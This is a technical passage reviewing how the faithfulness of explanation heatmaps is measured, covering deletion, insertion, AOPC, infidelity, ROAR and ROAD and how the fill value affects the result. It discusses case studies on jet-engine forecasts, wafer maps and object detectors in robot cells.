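Bach and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2015 on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using images of 1,011 threes and 983 fours. Almost every pixel in those images is either black or white, so they flipped pixels to the opposite colour instead of choosing a fill value. The network's average score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and very slowly when they started with the pixels scored closest to zero.

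Some of the high-scoring pixels were blank. A three differs from an eight by the gaps on its left side, and flipping the top-scoring pixels of a three turned it into an eight. The network therefore depended on pixels that a person outlining the digit would have left out.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They replaced square regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, in order of relevance, and measured the area over the perturbation curve:

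AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ over k from 0 to L of [ f(x) − f(x after k removals) ], averaged over all images

The AOPC is the average fall in the output, so larger is better. In the four-input example it is 6.4 for the correct order, 5 for a random one and 3.6 for the reverse. If the L removals cover every input, the AOPC gives nearly the same information as the deletion area. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image. This limits the test to the part of the map a reader is likely to look at, but it misses errors lower in the ranking. In the four-input example, stopping after one removal gives an AOPC of 2.5 for any map that ranks x₁ first, however it ranks the other inputs.

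Researchers compared three kinds of map on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and relevance propagation came first on every collection. The same researchers had invented relevance propagation, though they point out that the test does not depend on the method's conservation rule.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the tests their present names and form in *RISE*. Their deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value until none of the originals remain, while their insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels. Both tests record the probability of the predicted class throughout and compute the area under the probability curve. For a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the RISE method had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677, LIME 0.122 and 0.694,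 and occlusion with a sliding window 0.142 and 0.662.

RISE scored best on both measures, but the result is hard to interpret. RISE builds its maps by masking parts of the image, which is very close to what the deletion test does. The comparison also includes no random map, so readers can't tell from these figures whether 0.142 is a good or bad score.

### Random order and input magnitude

A deletion area can be interpreted only against a reference value, because it depends on how much the model concentrates on a few inputs as well as on how good the map is. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ with all inputs at 1, every deletion order gives an area of 0.5, including the order from a perfect map. For the model with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, a map that scores 0.5 does no better than a random order does on average.

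The remedy is to run the same test with the inputs in random order, over many shuffles, and report the average and spread. In the four-input example, x₃ and x₄ are interchangeable, so 2 of the 24 possible orders are perfect, and a single shuffle would have a 1 in 12 chance of matching the best possible map by luck.

Some established methods fail this comparison. Samek and colleagues found that gradient-magnitude maps did worse than random order on one of their three image collections. They suspect that its photographs differed too much from the network's training images, which made the gradients unreliable. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes a random map in its insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Occlusion and gradient-times-input each scored below the random map in three of four comparisons. In *Finding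 the right XAI method* (2023), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues report each method's skill relative to a random map, for networks that predict the decade from a map of global temperatures.

A map can beat a random order without reflecting the model. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and the readings are 5, 3, 1 and 1. Sorting the inputs by the size of the reading gives an area of 0.325, the best possible, and requires no access to the model. Large readings are far from the fill, so replacing them tends to move the output whatever the model has learned. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so some of its apparent success could come from this effect. A map should therefore also beat an order based on input magnitude.

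Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, ran both controls on a weather-forecasting network. Each input has about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields. A field is one variable, such as temperature at a given altitude, at one of two past times. They removed numbers by setting them to their average in the training data, then measured how much the forecast for one place changed. They tested one forecast made during a hurricane, 50 chosen at random and 50 with very large errors.

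Removing single numbers in the order given by Integrated Gradients changed the forecasts more than either control did. Removing whole fields gave a less clear result in the hurricane case, because the fields with the highest relevance were partly the same as those with the largest magnitude. Lucatelli and colleagues then removed each field alone and found that the change in the forecast correlated more strongly with the field's relevance than with its magnitude.

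They also exempted the most recent value of the forecast variable from removal. The network copies this value straight to its output, so removing it always changes the forecast a great deal, and any ranking that happened to put it first would look faithful. An industrial model that receives its own last wear estimate as an input might need the same exemption.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

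Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. A map that gives x₁ a score of 5 gets the same result as one that gives it 5,000 if both rank the inputs in the same order. Two other measures also use the size of the scores.

Faithfulness correlation, in the version by Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, removes many random groups of inputs, all of the same size, and compares the fall in the output with the sum of the group's scores φ:

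correlation over groups S of ( Σ of φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at its baseline) )

This measure tests groups of variables from throughout the ranking, whereas a deletion curve tests only the one sequence that starts at the top. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because it covers only a sample of the possible groups. The simulated chemical plant, with 52 variables, has nearly 16 billion possible groups of ten.

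A correlation doesn't change if someone multiplies all the scores by ten or adds the same amount to each. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, removes that freedom by measuring the squared error between the predicted and the actual change:

infidelity = average over I of ( I·φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

I is a list of amounts to subtract from the inputs, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses, and I·φ multiplies each amount by its input's score and sums the results. The formula treats scores as slopes, so if the scores are already contributions, the tester must first divide each one by its input's distance from the baseline. Infidelity also allows noisy or partial changes, whereas the correlation only switches inputs to a baseline.

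The table gives the three measures for four possible maps of f = 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄. The correlation and the infidelity are computed by removing one input at a time.

| Scores for x₁ to x₄ | Deletion area (low is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.325 | 1 | 0 |
| 50, 30, 10, 10 | 0.325 | 1 | 729 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.325 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
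| 3, 4, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Deletion and correlation both rank the scores 50, 30, 10, 10 above 3, 4, 1, 1, while infidelity rates the second list much better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals also occur between infidelity and two measures from language processing. They argue that better measurement won't remove the disagreement, because a list of scores doesn't come with a statement of what the scores mean about the model. The choice of test has to depend on how the scores will be used. A technician deciding which sensor to check first only needs the order to be right, so a deletion test is reasonable. Someone who reads "this sensor takes 12 cycles off the forecast" is relying on the size of the score, which a deletion test doesn't check.

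How the tester changes the inputs can also decide in advance which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues worked out which map has the lowest possible infidelity for various kinds of change. It is the occlusion map if the tester removes single inputs, the gradient for tiny changes to single inputs, and the Shapley values for groups of inputs drawn with particular probabilities. A laboratory that tests by removing single inputs therefore learns very little from finding that occlusion is the most faithful method.

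### Redundant and interacting inputs

The four-input model is a plain sum, so each input has the same effect whichever others are present. Industrial models rarely behave like that. Two extreme cases, again with all inputs at 1 and a fill of 0, show what happens to the curves:

| Model | Deletion area, any order | Insertion area, any order |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ (every input necessary) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
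| max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) (any input sufficient) | 0.875 | 0.875 |

For the product, the first removal takes the output to zero, so even a random order gets a deletion area of 0.125, which looks excellent. For the maximum, the output stays the same until the last input is removed, so even the best map seems to fail. The insertion areas alone would lead to the opposite verdict in both cases. The random-order control reveals the problem because its areas match the map's exactly.

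Partial redundancy is more common and harder to notice. An example is f = 6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 3x₃ + x₄, where x₁ and x₂ are duplicate sensors, as in the two-thermometer alarm. Occlusion gives scores of 0, 0, 3 and 1. Deleting inputs from the highest score down removes the most important pair last and gives an area of 0.6, only slightly better than the random average of 0.625. The occlusion scores are correct about single failures, but the deletion test removes inputs cumulatively. The Shapley values are 3, 3, 3 and 1, which give an area of 0.5 or 0.575 depending on how the software breaks the three-way tie.

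Interactions between inputs can also make some infidelity unavoidable. If f = x₁ × x₂ and both inputs are 1, setting either or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. No pair of scores can predict all three results. The best compromise is ⅔ each, which predicts falls of ⅔, ⅔ and 1⅓. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) computed this kind of minimum error for products of up to 20 inputs and conjectured, from a fitted curve, that the total error grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

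For d inputs that all equal 1, the smallest total squared error is 2ᵈ/(d + 1) − 1, which agrees closely with the fitted curve at 10 and 20 inputs. This total grows with d because it covers 2ᵈ subsets, but the average squared error per subset shrinks. The error for a single input can still be large. With 20 inputs the average is about 0.05, yet the best map predicts that removing one input will lower the output by about 0.1, when the output actually drops by 1. An engineer who relied on this map to assess single sensor failures would greatly underestimate their effect.

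According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp, compact maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones, which bring in useful secondary details sooner. Redundancy probably contributes to this bias too. *TimeREISE* (2022) similarly found that, for sensor-type data, noisy, spiky maps from gradient methods were better suited to insertion than to deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because its decisive early steps stay close to the real input, while insertion begins from an artificial one. That is a fair reason to give deletion more weight, but insertion separately tests whether the highlighted inputs are enough to produce the output. A map that does well on only one of the two tests needs a closer look.

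### Remaining-life forecasts for jet engines

Nguyen and colleagues applied these tests to three small networks they trained on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated jet-engine data: a convolutional network, which scans the readings for short patterns; an LSTM, which reads them in sequence and keeps a running memory; and a transformer. Each model takes sensor readings from the last 30 cycles (roughly, flights) and forecasts the engine's remaining life, capped at 125 cycles. On FD001, the simplest of the four data subsets, the typical error (root mean square) was 15.5 cycles for the LSTM, 16.1 for the transformer and 18.7 for the convolutional network. They deliberately chose ordinary models because they were studying the maps.

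The researchers computed three kinds of map for 40 test engines. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zero, which is each sensor's training average after rescaling. Occlusion set three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero at a time. The attention map came from the transformer's last layer and shows how strongly the final cycle draws on each earlier one. It has one value per cycle, which the researchers copied to every sensor, so it can't distinguish between sensors.

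The deletion test set the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the readings to zero. The insertion test put the same readings into a window of zeros.

| Map | Network | Change in forecast after deleting the top 20% (cycles) | Distance from the original forecast after inserting the top 20% (cycles) | Stability under noise | Seed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
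| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.98 | not reported |

The stability column gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after adding a little random noise to the sensor readings. All three methods score 0.98, so stability doesn't distinguish a map whose top readings move the forecast by 36 cycles from one whose top readings move it by 13. Yeh and colleagues had already observed that a map that never changes is perfectly stable but useless. Seed agreement, which compares the maps of two LSTMs trained from different random starting points, was only moderate.

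Nguyen and colleagues conclude that engineers should use Integrated Gradients or occlusion and treat attention only as a visualisation. The advice is sensible, since a mechanic can't tell which sensor to check from a map without sensor scores. But the deletion figures support it less strongly than they appear to. The attention map comes from a different network, a transformer, so the gap between 13 and 36 cycles depends on both the quality of the maps and the sensitivity of the models. A transformer that responds less to missing data would show a smaller change with any map. Running Integrated Gradients on the transformer would have separated the two effects.

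The deletion test also removes different patterns of data depending on the map. Because attention gives every sensor the same score within a cycle, its top 20% is six complete cycles out of 30. Engine wear is gradual, so the other 24 cycles probably contain much the same information. Integrated Gradients can instead select one informative sensor across the entire window, and removing it leaves the network with no other source of that information. Redundancy between cycles may therefore explain some of attention's poor result.

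The study reports no random-order control. Setting a random fifth of the readings to zero would also move the forecast, perhaps by 5 cycles or perhaps by 25, and without that number we can't tell how much of the 36-cycle change is due to the map. The control would have needed little computation, since twenty shuffles at four removal levels for 40 engines come to 3,200 runs of a network small enough to train on an ordinary processor. Attention would need a separate control that removes whole cycles at random.

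The researchers repeated the deletion test on FD002 and FD004, where the engines operate under six different conditions, using one LSTM and 20 engines for each dataset. Deleting the top 20% moved the forecast by 60.8 cycles for occlusion and 41.5 for Integrated Gradients on FD002, and by 51.6 and 35.1 on FD004. Occlusion therefore leads by almost half on both datasets, whereas Integrated Gradients was very slightly ahead on FD001, although the researchers write that the ranking does not reverse. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it builds its map by setting readings to zero, which is also how the test deletes them. A further check on a table of machine failures found that zeroing a tree model's top features moved its score, as expected.

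### Detectors that watch people and robots

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence, so there is no single output to plot. Plotting the highest confidence for the relevant class anywhere in the image can make a good map look bad. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a picture of two people beside a robot arm. The map explains the detection of one person, and the test erases the pixels that matter for that detection. The curve stays high because the detector still reports the other person with high confidence.

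Their correction, D-Deletion, counts only boxes that overlap the original one:

D-Deletion = area under the curve, over steps k, of max over boxes j of [ Oⱼ × 1(Cⱼ = C) × 1(IoU(dⱼ, d) > γ) ]

Oⱼ is the confidence of box j after step k, Cⱼ is its class, and C and d are the class and position of the detection being tested. Each 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the tester sets the threshold γ. Dropping the IoU condition gives the ordinary deletion test.

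An earlier test also took location into account. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, and tested it by tracking how similar the detector's output remained to the original detection. D-Deletion replaces that graded similarity with a yes-or-no condition on overlap.

Andres and colleagues tested LIME, RISE and D-RISE on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with two sets of images from real robot cells. One set shows a person working beside a robot arm and has 18 test images. The other shows battery kits during assembly and has only seven images, all of which they used for the maps. Lower is better for both measures.

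| Object | LIME: deletion, D-Deletion | RISE: deletion, D-Deletion | D-RISE: deletion, D-Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.076, 0.063 | 0.183, 0.124 | 0.126, 0.082 |
| Robot gripper | 0.469, 0.032 | 0.264, 0.006 | 0.278, 0.006 |
| Individual battery | 0.755, 0.281 | 0.766, 0.436 | 0.621, 0.031 |
| Average of the five battery-kit classes | 0.200, 0.084 | 0.286, 0.147 | 0.245, 0.034 |

The benefit is clearest for the batteries. Each image contains several identical ones, and all three methods score poorly on ordinary deletion. On D-Deletion, D-RISE scores far better than LIME and RISE because it draws a map for each battery, while they draw one for the whole class. In the battery-kit averages, LIME is best by ordinary deletion and D-RISE is best by D-Deletion. However, D-RISE has a built-in advantage on D-Deletion because it computes its maps from overlap and confidence, the same quantities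 that D-Deletion scores.

There is less evidence about people. Andres and colleagues illustrate the two-person case that motivates the measure but do not test it, because no image in the human-robot set contains more than one person. LIME beat D-RISE on both measures for the person class, but this does not show in the averages they emphasise. They also tried a sliding-window method, which returned no map for people and other large objects. They left those cases out of its scores, so its averages do not cover people, the class that matters most in a robot cell.

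The two measures should nearly agree in the gripper row because each image contains at most one gripper, but ordinary deletion is about 0.27 for both RISE and D-RISE, while D-Deletion is 0.006. The detector must have kept detecting grippers in boxes that no longer matched the original, either because the box had moved or because the erased patches produced false detections. D-Deletion counts either case as a disappearance.

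The choice of test depends on what the detector is for. If the robot stops whenever anyone is in the cell, the ordinary deletion curve tracks the output that triggers the stop, and a second person in view is a legitimate reason for the curve to stay high. If the robot slows down according to the distance to the nearest person, failing to detect that person is dangerous even when the detector still finds others, so D-Deletion is the better test. The threshold γ must still be chosen carefully, because a box that has shrunk to cover only someone's legs may fall below it and score the same as no detection.

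## How the replacement value changes the result

A classifier for images of 64 × 64 pixels needs 4,096 numbers every time it runs, so an engineer who removes a pixel has to put another number in its place. The choice of this number, called the fill, can turn a good deletion result into a bad one. Zero is the usual choice because it is easy to program, but it means something different in each kind of data.

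On a wafer map, zero marks the area outside the wafer, so setting a chip to zero makes it neither passed nor failed and leaves a hole that no real wafer has. In a standardised sensor signal, zero is the average reading. Replacing a reading with zero can therefore give an engine close to failure an ordinary exhaust temperature, which is itself evidence of health. In an unprocessed photograph, zero is black, but many image networks first subtract the average colour of ImageNet's photographs, which makes zero a brownish grey.

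### Strange inputs and leftover evidence

A fill can create an off-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this alone lowers accuracy by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A standard network that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right, but networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

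Comparing a heatmap's removal order with a random one corrects for part of this damage, since random removal also produces strange images. But random removal scatters small holes over the whole image, while following a typical heatmap removes one solid region, and a network may tolerate one kind of damage much better than the other.

A gentler fill, such as blurring, can have the opposite fault of leaving evidence behind. A blurred scratch may still be a faint dark line, which is enough for the classifier to keep its prediction. The relevance map then scores poorly even though it found the scratch. The shape of the replaced region can also reveal information. For example, setting a ring of failed chips to zero leaves a ring of zeros.

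In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested the same maps with several replacement values. They replaced up to half of the readings in each series, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and averaged the gap between the two confidence curves. This degradation score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score favours the map, and a negative one suggests that it ranks the readings backwards. The table gives the scores of occlusion maps for two networks on Wafer, a public collection of sensor recordings from semiconductor processing.

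| Fill | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the readings just before | 0.329 | 0.058 |
| Zero | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Random noise | −0.164 | −0.204 |

When the replacement value is the local average, ResNet's maps look far better than InceptionTime's. Using zero reverses that ranking, and using noise makes both sets of maps look worse than useless. The maps and the networks are the same in every row.

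The scores also depend on the class. Baer and colleagues compute an adjusted score by subtracting half the difference between the two classes' averages. When the classes are equally large, as in their samples, the adjusted score equals the average of the lower-scoring class. For ResNet's maps with the local-average fill, the adjustment lowers the score from 0.329 to 0.038, so one class scored about 0.04 and the other about 0.62. They suspect that networks associate certain values with a class. If so, filling with one of those values strengthens the prediction of that class when it should weaken it. In condition monitoring, the healthy class is probably the one affected. Replacing a healthy machine's readings with average ones produces readings that still look healthy, so even a good map can't make the confidence fall.

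### When the map and the test share a fill

Many mapping methods also need a replacement value, and a test that uses the same value favours them. Suppose an alarm computes f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the readings are 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero, the inputs contribute 2 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. If the baseline is each sensor's average, say 0 and 2, the contributions are 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Each map is correct for its own baseline. In a deletion test that fills with zeros, the area under the curve is 0.45 for the first map and 0.55 for the second, which is worse than the random average of 0.5. Filling with 0 and 2 instead would reverse which map scores better.

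A faithfulness test is circular if it uses the same replacement value as the relevance map it evaluates, because it favors that map over maps computed with other values. The test is still legitimate when that value is the relevant one in practice, for example zero if a broken sensor outputs zero. However, the result doesn't carry over to other replacement values, and a comparison between methods should include at least one value that none of them used.

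### Four networks on the same wafers

The wafer study by Jia and colleagues, published in May 2026, shows how much the result of a faithfulness test can depend on the replacement value. They used 172,950 labelled wafer maps and kept all wafers from the same manufacturing lot together, so the test wafers came from lots not used in training. The study covered four networks. ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks, Swin is a transformer that, like them, reduces the image to progressively coarser grids, and the fourth is a plain vision transformer. Jia and colleagues explained each network with the method usually used for its design, Grad-CAM for the first three and attention rollout for the vision transformer.

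They trained each network from three random starts and tested 198 wafers per start, 22 from each class, or 594 per network. One start for Swin failed to learn, so they replaced it. The last three columns of the table come from a single start and 198 wafers.

| Network and its own map | Accuracy averaged over classes | Deletion, zero fill | Insertion, zero fill | Random order, deletion, zero fill | RISE, deletion, zero fill | Own map, deletion, blur fill |
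|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 80% | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With zero fill, Grad-CAM on the two most accurate networks did no better than a random order. This fits with how little those maps changed from wafer to wafer, since a nearly fixed order can't follow evidence that is at the centre of one wafer and the edge of another. Such maps still get excellent stability scores. For DenseNet, the median similarity between maps of slightly altered copies of a wafer was about 0.99.

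The rollout result is harder to dismiss. Erasing the top 5% of pixels lowered the vision transformer's confidence by 0.36, compared with 0.03 for ResNet. Jia and colleagues also ran the control that the jet-engine study lacked and applied a second method, Grad-CAM, to the same transformer. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as random, so the low area is due to rollout and not to an unusually fragile network. The transformer's lower accuracy does not explain the low area either, because on 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, its rollout area was 0.216, while the other networks' areas ranged from 0.45 to 0.55.

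RISE did better still and brought all four networks to 0.13 or below. Part of its lead may come from the fill, since its random masks and the test both use zero, and Jia and colleagues give no blur-fill result for RISE that would check this. Because the test ran the real networks, the RISE figures still show that each network has an order of erasure that quickly destroys its confidence, and that Grad-CAM did not find it.

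The blur test replaced pixels with a smoothed copy of the wafer instead of zeros. On those 198 wafers, Rollout's area rose from 0.221 to 0.693. ResNet's Grad-CAM, whose score with zero fill was indistinguishable from chance, had the best score of the four with blur. Jia and colleagues think blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise. Rollout marks small spots, so this would worsen its score the most.

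They prefer zero for wafers because it removes the evidence completely. That is a reasonable argument against blur but a weaker one for zero, because zero puts background where chips should be. Setting failed chips to "passed" would remove the defect and leave a wafer that a factory could produce. It would not change chips that had already passed, so it could test only whether the network relies on the failures. The blur result also lacks a random-order control, so there is no baseline for judging whether 0.559 is good or bad.

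The defect-free class had the highest deletion area of the nine classes for DenseNet (0.873) and the vision transformer (0.593), and the second highest for ResNet and Swin. Erasing chips from a defect-free wafer doesn't readily make it look scratched. An average over all nine classes combines these high scores with much lower ones, such as rollout's 0.094 on edge rings.

### Photographs of defective products

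Jia and colleagues repeated the test on MVTec AD, a public collection of product photographs with outlines of the real defects. They fine-tuned the same four designs, pretrained on photographs, to separate good products from defective ones. The results cover one random start and 200 defective products. Overlap is the intersection over union of the heatmap's brighter half and the area inside the defect's outline. Because the brighter half covers half the picture, a defect that fills a tenth of the picture can't score above 0.2.

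| Network and its own map | Deletion | Insertion | Overlap with defect | RISE: deletion | RISE: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 | 0.886 | 0.165 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 | 0.709 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 | 0.938 | 0.206 |
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 | 0.656 | 0.116 |

Rollout overlapped with real defects better than any other map in the table, but it had the worst deletion area of the four networks' own maps. An inspector who judged these heatmaps on plausibility, by comparing them with the defect outlines, would choose the one whose highlighted pixels mattered least to its network in the deletion test.

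RISE performed strongly on wafers but was worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used it, even though RISE and the test again used the same fill. A matching fill therefore helps a method but does not guarantee a good result. Jia and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks represent images too differently for one method to suit them all.

A simpler explanation is that a photograph with blank patches of fill may itself look like a defective product. For RISE on DenseNet, the deletion and insertion areas are both about 0.94, so the network's confidence in "defective" stayed near its maximum as pixels were removed and as they were restored. A network that classifies a blank picture as defective would produce such figures with any map. Running the network once on an image made entirely of fill would show whether this happened, and would be a sensible first step in any deletion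 test.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed training the network on images with pixels replaced, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar when it is tested. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a relevance map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means the map found pixels that carry information about the class. They repeated this for five levels of removal from 10% to 90%, with five training runs at each level.

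On three large image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random order. Only two techniques clearly did better than a random order. Both combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, one by squaring the maps and the other by taking their variance.

The main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the original network very likely used the missing pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the score as more an indication of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. That difference is serious for a factory. Suppose a network detects chalk circles instead of scratches, and a faithful map highlights the chalk. ROAR erases the chalk and trains a new network, which learns to detect the scratches. Accuracy stays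 high, so the map gets a poor score even though it correctly exposed the shortcut.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial example in support of retraining has the same problem. They generated 16 readings, of which four carry information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the twelve. With retraining, it held until all twelve were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. But a single large disturbance affects all 16 readings, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate it and subtract it from the four. The original model probably did depend on the twelve, just as a model may use air temperature to correct a bearing's reading, so the test without retraining described that model more accurately. Retraining measured how well a new model could predict the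 label from the remaining data.

ROAR also gives blurry maps better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing one method's maps brought their ROAR results level with those of methods that produce smoother maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) later tested this effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Smoothing improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it uses only the finished map and so can't add information about the network.

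ROAR favours smooth heatmaps because removing a solid region from an image destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds by removing half of each image without using any heatmap. When they removed scattered pixels, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy, because the neighbours of a missing pixel have nearly the same colour. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 28%. Most industrial heatmaps are smooth, especially Grad-CAM's, so a good ROAR score is weak evidence that they are faithful.

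### Interpolated, generated and averaged fills

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of removed pixels. If a map always selects the left side of the image for one class and the right side for another, the network can classify images by that pattern alone. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels a map had selected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

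Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to find. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = ⅙ × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the equations depend on one another, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact smoothness.

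Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. When a fixed value replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With interpolated values, it rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so the researchers dropped the retraining. This cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds and let them test the original network rather than a retrained one.

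ROAD is a good default for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are alike. It doesn't remove the bias towards blur, since smoothing still improved scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. It also works poorly on some industrial data. Interpolating between a passed chip and a failed one produces a value that represents neither. If the removed pixels lie inside a larger defect, their neighbours are defective too, so the interpolated values reproduce the defect.

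A generative fill uses a second trained model to fill the gap with plausible content. Rong and colleagues tried one but preferred interpolation because it needs no further training. *GANMEX* applies the idea to the map's baseline. It compares an image with a generated image of another class instead of with black, and its maps did better under ROAR than maps with a zero baseline. For inspection, this comes close to testing what an engineer wants to know, which is what the classifier would do if this bracket had no scratch. But the answer now depends on two models. A generator trained on few scratches might leave half of one in place or also change the lighting, and either mistake would count against the map in the test.

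Averaging over several fills is an existing practice for time series, as Baer and colleagues mention. It avoids choosing a single fill, a choice nobody can fully justify, but it can hide how much the result depends on the fill. The occlusion maps for ResNet on the Wafer data score 0.08 when averaged over all six fills that Baer and colleagues tried. That average suggests the maps are slightly useful, but the separate scores range from −0.16 to 0.33. Reporting the separate scores takes no extra computation and shows this variation.

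### Training on masked inputs

All these remedies adapt the replacement value to a finished model. The alternative is to adapt the model by training it on incomplete inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that learns by restoring words hidden behind a special mask symbol. Replacing a word with that symbol later therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on.

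Their paper, from August 2026, defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, meaning the set of changes that someone intends to make to the model's input or internal values, and a tolerance ξ. An explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the effect of every change in the family to within the tolerance: | actual change in output − predicted change | ≤ ξ.
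- **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered states, either directly or through an explicit constraint.

Under the first condition, a map can be called faithful only with respect to a stated family of removals. For the product x₁ × x₂ with both inputs at 1, scores of 1 and 1 are exact if the family contains only single removals. If the family also contains the removal of both inputs, those scores are off by 1 for that removal, and scores of ⅔ each are faithful only at a tolerance of ⅓ or more. An engineer worried about one sensor failing needs the scores of 1 and 1, but they would badly mislead the engineer if two sensors shared a power supply and could fail together.

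Jia and colleagues trained their wafer networks on rotated, flipped and noisy wafers but not on wafers with erased chips, so under the validity condition even an area of 0.09 doesn't establish faithfulness. The condition may be too strict, because a network can respond sensibly to kinds of input that weren't in its training data. But nobody knows in advance whether it will, so it's reasonable to expect whoever relies on the test to show that it does.

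Masked training is probably the best remedy for sensor data, because readings go missing in service anyway and a model should cope with that. It has to be done before release, since retraining a model already in use produces a new model that needs all its tests again. The training masks must also resemble those used in the later test. If a network was trained only with scattered gaps, an input may still be unlike its training data when the test follows a relevance map and removes one sensor for an entire hour.

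### Metrics that contradict each other

The choice of metric causes as much disagreement as the choice of replacement value. Rong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Tomsett and colleagues, which found low agreement between metrics that need no retraining. LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that scored 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, warned that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable.

Later work has not resolved this. In the 2026 MVTec results, ResNet's Grad-CAM ranks first of the four networks' own maps by deletion and last by insertion. The network may be part of the reason, because one that needs most of the image to reach its answer loses confidence early in deletion and regains it late in insertion, whichever map is used. This effect can't be separated from the quality of the explanation using only a table of raw areas under the curves.

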